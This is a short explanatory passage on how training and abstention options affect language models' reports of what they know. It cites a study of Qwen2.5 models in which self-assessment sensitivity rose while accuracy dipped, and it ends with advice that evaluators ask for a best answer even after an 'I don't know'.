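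Some of these denials may be reasonable. A model that is 60 percent sure of an answer could respond "I don't know" even though the answer would be right most of the time. Some of the right answers may also have been guesses.

Training can change a model's reports about its knowledge without adding to that knowledge. Park and colleagues rewarded models for answering questions correctly and for correctly judging whether they could answer them. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the sensitivity of these judgments rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while accuracy on the questions fell from 42.9 to 41.9 percent.

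Allowing a model to abstain can also hide knowledge. After the same training, Qwen2.5 3B answered 51.2 percent of the questions correctly, but only 40.9 percent when the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know". To find out whether a model holds a fact, an evaluator should therefore ask for its best answer even if it responds "I don't know", and record that response separately.
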